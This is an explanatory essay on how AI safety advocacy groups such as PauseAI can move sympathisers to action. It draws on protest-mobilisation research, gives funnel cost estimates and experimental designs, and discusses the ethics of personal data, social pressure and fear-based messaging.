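The best-known study of how supporters drop out before a protest is about the Dutch peace movement. In October 1983, about 550,000 people demonstrated in The Hague against the deployment of nuclear cruise missiles. Klandermans and Oegema, in *Potentials, Networks, Motivations, and Barriers* (1987), interviewed residents of one Dutch town before and after the demonstration. They distinguished four stages on the way to taking part. The results below are rounded.

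| Stage | Share of residents remaining | Lost at this stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sympathised with the movement | 75% | A quarter of residents |
| Movement's appeal reached them | 60% | A fifth of sympathisers |
| Wanted to go | 10% | Five-sixths of those reached |
| Went | 4% | Three-fifths of those who wanted to go |

One town is a small sample, but the 4% is close to the national turnout, since the Netherlands had about 14 million people.

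The table shows how much each remedy could have raised turnout. If the appeal had reached every sympathiser and nothing else had changed, turnout would have risen from 4% to 5%. If everyone who wanted to go had gone, it would have reached 10%. Increasing motivation could have raised turnout the most, although people who needed a lot of persuading would probably have dropped out more often afterwards.

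AI safety groups may lose far more people at the second stage than the Dutch movement did, because they are small and few worried people have heard from them. When a volunteer from PauseAI's Australian branch first met a politician's aide, the aide said no constituent had ever raised AI. The volunteer found this hard to believe, given how worried Australians said they were in polls. A group can find its weakest stage by asking worried people whether anyone has invited them to act, whether they wanted to, and what stopped them.

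Campaigns can reach people who have never heard from them by asking them to act, preferably in person. *Extracting Participation in Collective Action from Social Media* (2025) describes this stage as informing people about upcoming events, but inviting people seems to do more than informing them. In a randomised experiment in New Haven, Alan Gerber and Donald Green (2000) found that a visit from a canvasser raised voter turnout by nearly 9 percentage points among the people who answered the door. Letters to voters had a much smaller effect. Writing to a senator is less familiar than voting, so a visit could have quite a different effect on whether people write.

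People who have heard the appeal also need to think that acting on it could achieve something. A law on AI would protect everyone, including those who did nothing to get it passed, so anyone who thinks only of their own interests will leave the work to others. *The social psychology of protest* (Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans, 2013) reviews several studies in which people who thought protest worked were more likely to take part. Some of them may have come to believe in protest because they had taken part. But in the British trial described earlier, examples of successful protests got more people to click through to a petition or a tool for contacting their MP, which suggests that belief can also lead to action. A group that asks people to write letters should therefore explain what the letters are for. For example, "The senator will decide in June whether to hold a hearing" is better than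 "make your voice heard".

The effect of company on whether people act is more complicated. In 1964, the Freedom Summer campaign recruited students to register Black voters in Mississippi, where the students risked being beaten or killed. Doug McAdam compared the students who went with those who applied but withdrew, in *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986). Both groups believed strongly in the cause, but those who went knew more of the other participants. Klandermans adds that people who expect a low turnout tend to stay at home, which makes their prediction come true.

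*Free-Riding for Future* (2021), a field experiment on a climate protest in German cities, found the opposite. People became less likely to attend when they expected more of the others to go, by about two-thirds of a percentage point for each extra point of expected turnout. Perhaps they thought the protest would succeed without them. Both findings can be true if people want a friend to go with but don't much care about the size of the crowd. If so, "bring someone you know" is a safer appeal than "thousands are coming", and a group can test both on its own mailing list.

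*The Mobilization Dropout Race* (Van Laer, 2017) supports treating motivation and having company as separate factors. Van Laer followed 2,100 actual and potential participants in a national climate demonstration in Belgium and found that motives and personal networks played different roles at different stages. Interviewing only marchers would have missed this, because they had all passed every stage.

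The last remedy is to remove obstacles. In surveys of 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010, 25% to 26% of people had signed a petition in the previous year, but only 6% to 7% had joined a lawful demonstration. The Australian volunteer spent about six hours writing a first email to a politician. The branch now gives newcomers sample emails and offers to send an experienced volunteer to their first meeting. But an easier action isn't always better. A legislator may pay more attention to 20 letters that took effort than to 200 identical ones, so the group should ask her aides about this before designing the form.

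### PauseAI's growth

PauseAI has tried to move people through all these stages, and its protests have grown. A handful of people came to its first protest in May 2023. In February 2026, about 300 marched in London at a protest held jointly with another group. PauseAI's UK branch estimates that attendance has doubled roughly every seven months.

The estimate depends heavily on how one counts the London march. A year earlier, the branch's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. Taking 50 as the starting point, the doubling time *d* in months is

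*d* = 12 / log₂(*N* / 50)

where *N* is the number of PauseAI supporters at the London march.

| Count for London | Doubling time | A million marchers by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 300 marchers | 4.6 months | August 2030 |
| Only half of them | 7.6 months | February 2034 |

Joseph Miller, who leads the UK branch, thinks 150 is too low, because many people came for both groups. He also says the total of 300 is very uncertain, and the other group put it at 500.

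There are better reasons not to extrapolate. A protest in February 2025 was unusually small because, Miller says, he was too busy to put much work into it. If attendance depends on the organisers' time, it will stop doubling when they run out of time. The first few hundred people may also be the easiest to find. Miller himself says nobody should take the specific figure of seven months seriously. His scenario for a march of a million people relies on an AI disaster alarming the public as well as on steady growth. If attendance was still doubling every seven months, it should have reached about 600 by September 2026, which is a simpler check on the trend.

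Turnout is also a poor guide to how many people will do the work between marches. In 2026 the UK branch had about 20 volunteers who spent more than three hours a month helping behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who would fairly reliably take part when asked. One of its aims is to have 10,000 dedicated volunteers. Miller, who was raising money at the time, guessed that this had a 20% chance of happening before AI transforms society, or 50% if the branch had ten staff.

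PauseAI says it spent less than $600,000 across more than 15 countries in its first three years. The money also paid for conferences, training and work with politicians, so dividing it by 300 marchers, which gives less than $2,000 each, overstates the spending per marcher. The total can also understate the resources needed, because much of the work was unpaid, including two years of full-time work by Maxime Fournes, now its chief executive. Fournes is more than 80% confident that ten times the resources would produce a large, effective movement in under two years. A larger budget would pay staff to do work that volunteers have done for free, so each additional marcher could cost more than the past figures suggest.

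### A funnel for two segments

A group can estimate its own costs with a funnel, which multiplies the size of a segment by the share of people who complete each step. Suppose the group wants people to send letters to a senator. It can address a large segment of mildly worried people or a small segment of people ready to act, like the "willing" part of the Alarmed in climate research. The inputs below are illustrative.

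| | Large, mildly worried | Small, ready to act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People in the segment | 2,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Share reached | 10% | 50% |
| People reached | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of those who sign up | 0.5% | 5% |
| Sign-ups | 1,000 | 500 |
| Share of sign-ups who write | 10% | 40% |
| Letters | 100 | 200 |
| Cost per person reached | $0.05 | $1 |
| Total cost | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost per letter | $100 | $50 |

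The small segment produces twice as many letters for the same money, although each person in it costs 20 times as much to reach. The size of the segment and the share reached don't affect the price of a letter, because they raise costs and letters equally:

cost per letter = cost per person reached / (sign-up rate × action rate)

But a segment's size limits how many letters it can produce. Even if the group reached everyone in the small segment, it would get only 400 letters. If it needed 1,000, it would have to address the large segment as well.

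To see which input decides the result, the group can vary each one over the range it considers plausible.

| Input | Plausible range | Cost per letter | Does the cheaper segment change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large segment: sign-up rate | 0.2% to 1.5% | $250 to $33 | Yes, above 1% |
| Large segment: action rate | 5% to 15% | $200 to $67 | No |
| Small segment: cost per person reached | $0.50 to $1.50 | $25 to $75 | No |
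| Small segment: sign-up rate | 4% to 7% | $63 to $36 | No |
| Small segment: action rate | 30% to 50% | $67 to $40 | No |

The choice between segments depends on the sign-up rate in the large segment. Doubling any of the rates would have the same effect on the cost per letter in its segment, but the group knows this rate least well. It can test the rate by spending $1,000 to reach 20,000 people in the large segment before committing the rest of its budget. About 100 sign-ups would confirm the original guess, and more than 200 would make the large segment the better choice.

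The funnel counts every letter as a result of the campaign, including letters people would have sent anyway. This matters most in the small segment, because its members are ready to act. If 120 of the 200 would have written without the campaign, the group paid $125 for each additional letter. The large segment would then be cheaper per additional letter, provided that hardly any of its members would have written on their own.

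### Checking whether the campaign works

The only reliable way to find out how many people would have written anyway is to withhold the appeal from some of them. The group could send the appeal to a random half of its 10,000 contacts in the small segment. A month later, it could ask both halves whether they had written, and ask those who had to forward the senator's reply as proof. If 2% of the first half had written and 1.2% of the second, the appeal would have produced 40 additional letters from 5,000 people. The 0.8-point difference would have a margin of error of about ±0.5 points, so the effect would probably be real but could be much smaller or larger than measured. The group could then send the appeal to the second half.

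This test counts actions because intentions are a poor substitute. *Axiological-Identitary Collective Action Model (AICAM)* recommends studying real protests where possible. For that study, researchers questioned participants and nearby non-participants at a 2017 demonstration in Madrid. Social Change Lab's funding proposal on Manifund lists a related risk, that messages which do well in an experiment may fail in a real campaign.

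Organisers' impressions are unreliable too. After the London march, participants discussed their concerns in small groups. PauseAI later wrote that people who had come because of AI's current harms ended up supporting a pause. One participant disputed this, saying people at each table had only listed their worries and nobody seemed to have changed their mind. The organisers could have settled the question by asking everyone to write down whether they supported a pause, once on arrival and again before leaving.

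Creators and local radio reach everyone in an area, so a group that uses them has to hold back whole areas. It might choose 40 similar towns, run the campaign in a random 20, and survey 100 new people in each town before and after. People in the same town tend to resemble each other, which reduces what the survey can show. The loss is

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of people surveyed per town and ρ is the correlation between the answers of people from the same town. If ρ is 0.02, the design effect is about 3, and 4,000 people provide only as much information as about 1,340 independent ones. Comparing the two sets of towns after the campaign would give a margin of error of about ±5 points. More towns with fewer people in each would be better for the same number of interviews.

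The group should also decide in advance when it will change course. For example, it might commit to stopping the appeal and spending the rest of the money on briefings if, by 1 June, the appeal has produced fewer than 80 additional letters or has cost more than $125 per additional letter. Without a date, the group could keep putting off the decision. It can then use the results for each stage to find what to fix. Many sign-ups but few letters suggest an obstacle or an unconvincing request, so buying more advertisements would be a mistake.

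### Warning signs

If a video gets many views but few sign-ups before the deadline, it may have reached the wrong people or included the wrong request. The group can keep the same creator and change the request at the end of the next video. If sign-ups still don't rise, it should look for a different audience.

Another bad sign is concern that rises in only one party. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that the movement must avoid the polarisation that happened with climate change "at all costs". But in national polls, concern was already rising among liberals and not among conservatives, so a group can't tell from its own before-and-after surveys whether its campaign caused the split. It needs to compare the party gap in the towns it reached with the gap in the towns it held back for comparison. If the campaign widened the gap, the group should try another speaker or a bill with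 sponsors from both parties before expanding.

A campaign can also gain new supporters while losing old ones. A founding director of PauseAI's Australian branch estimates that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. An AI safety researcher who went to the London march was unhappy that PauseAI's speaker there never mentioned extinction. If a broader message attracts 500 subscribers but drives away 20 people who organise events, the group may be worse off. It should count new subscribers and lapsed volunteers separately, and ask the volunteers why they left.

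### Limits on personal data and fear

A group that sorts people by their worries collects sensitive information. British and EU law gives special protection to data about political opinions, and a group will usually need explicit consent to record them, though there are exemptions. US rules vary by state. Whatever the law allows, a group that asks people about AI at sign-up should tell them that their answers will decide which messages they get. It should collect only the answers it will use, delete them when the campaign ends and never guess people's fears from data it has bought.

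Some effective methods are unethical. *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (Gerber, Green and Larimer, 2008) reports an experiment in Michigan in which some households received a letter listing who on their street had voted, with a promise to send an updated list after the next election. Turnout in those households rose by about 8 percentage points. An AI safety group might well get more people to write to their senator by threatening to tell their neighbours if they didn't, but it would be intimidating the people it claimed to represent.

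The group should also limit its use of fear. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone can't say so honestly without frightening people, and hiding the belief would be deceptive. But the group should say how uncertain the risk is, avoid presenting a fictional scenario as a forecast and always offer something useful to do. It shouldn't aim its most frightening material at children or at people who have said that worry about AI keeps them awake. The word "murder" in Spartz's title came from a detail in Anthropic's research paper. A reasonable test of such a title is whether viewers would still think it fair after reading the paper.

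Advocates must also consider what a frightened person might do. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an activist allegedly made a threat. Somebody later threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of its chief executive, Sam Altman, and an online account in the suspect's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". The post doesn't prove that the book caused the attack, and PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned violence after the earlier threat. A group that tells people their lives are in danger should still rule out violence in the same message and have someone ready to talk to a supporter who seems desperate.
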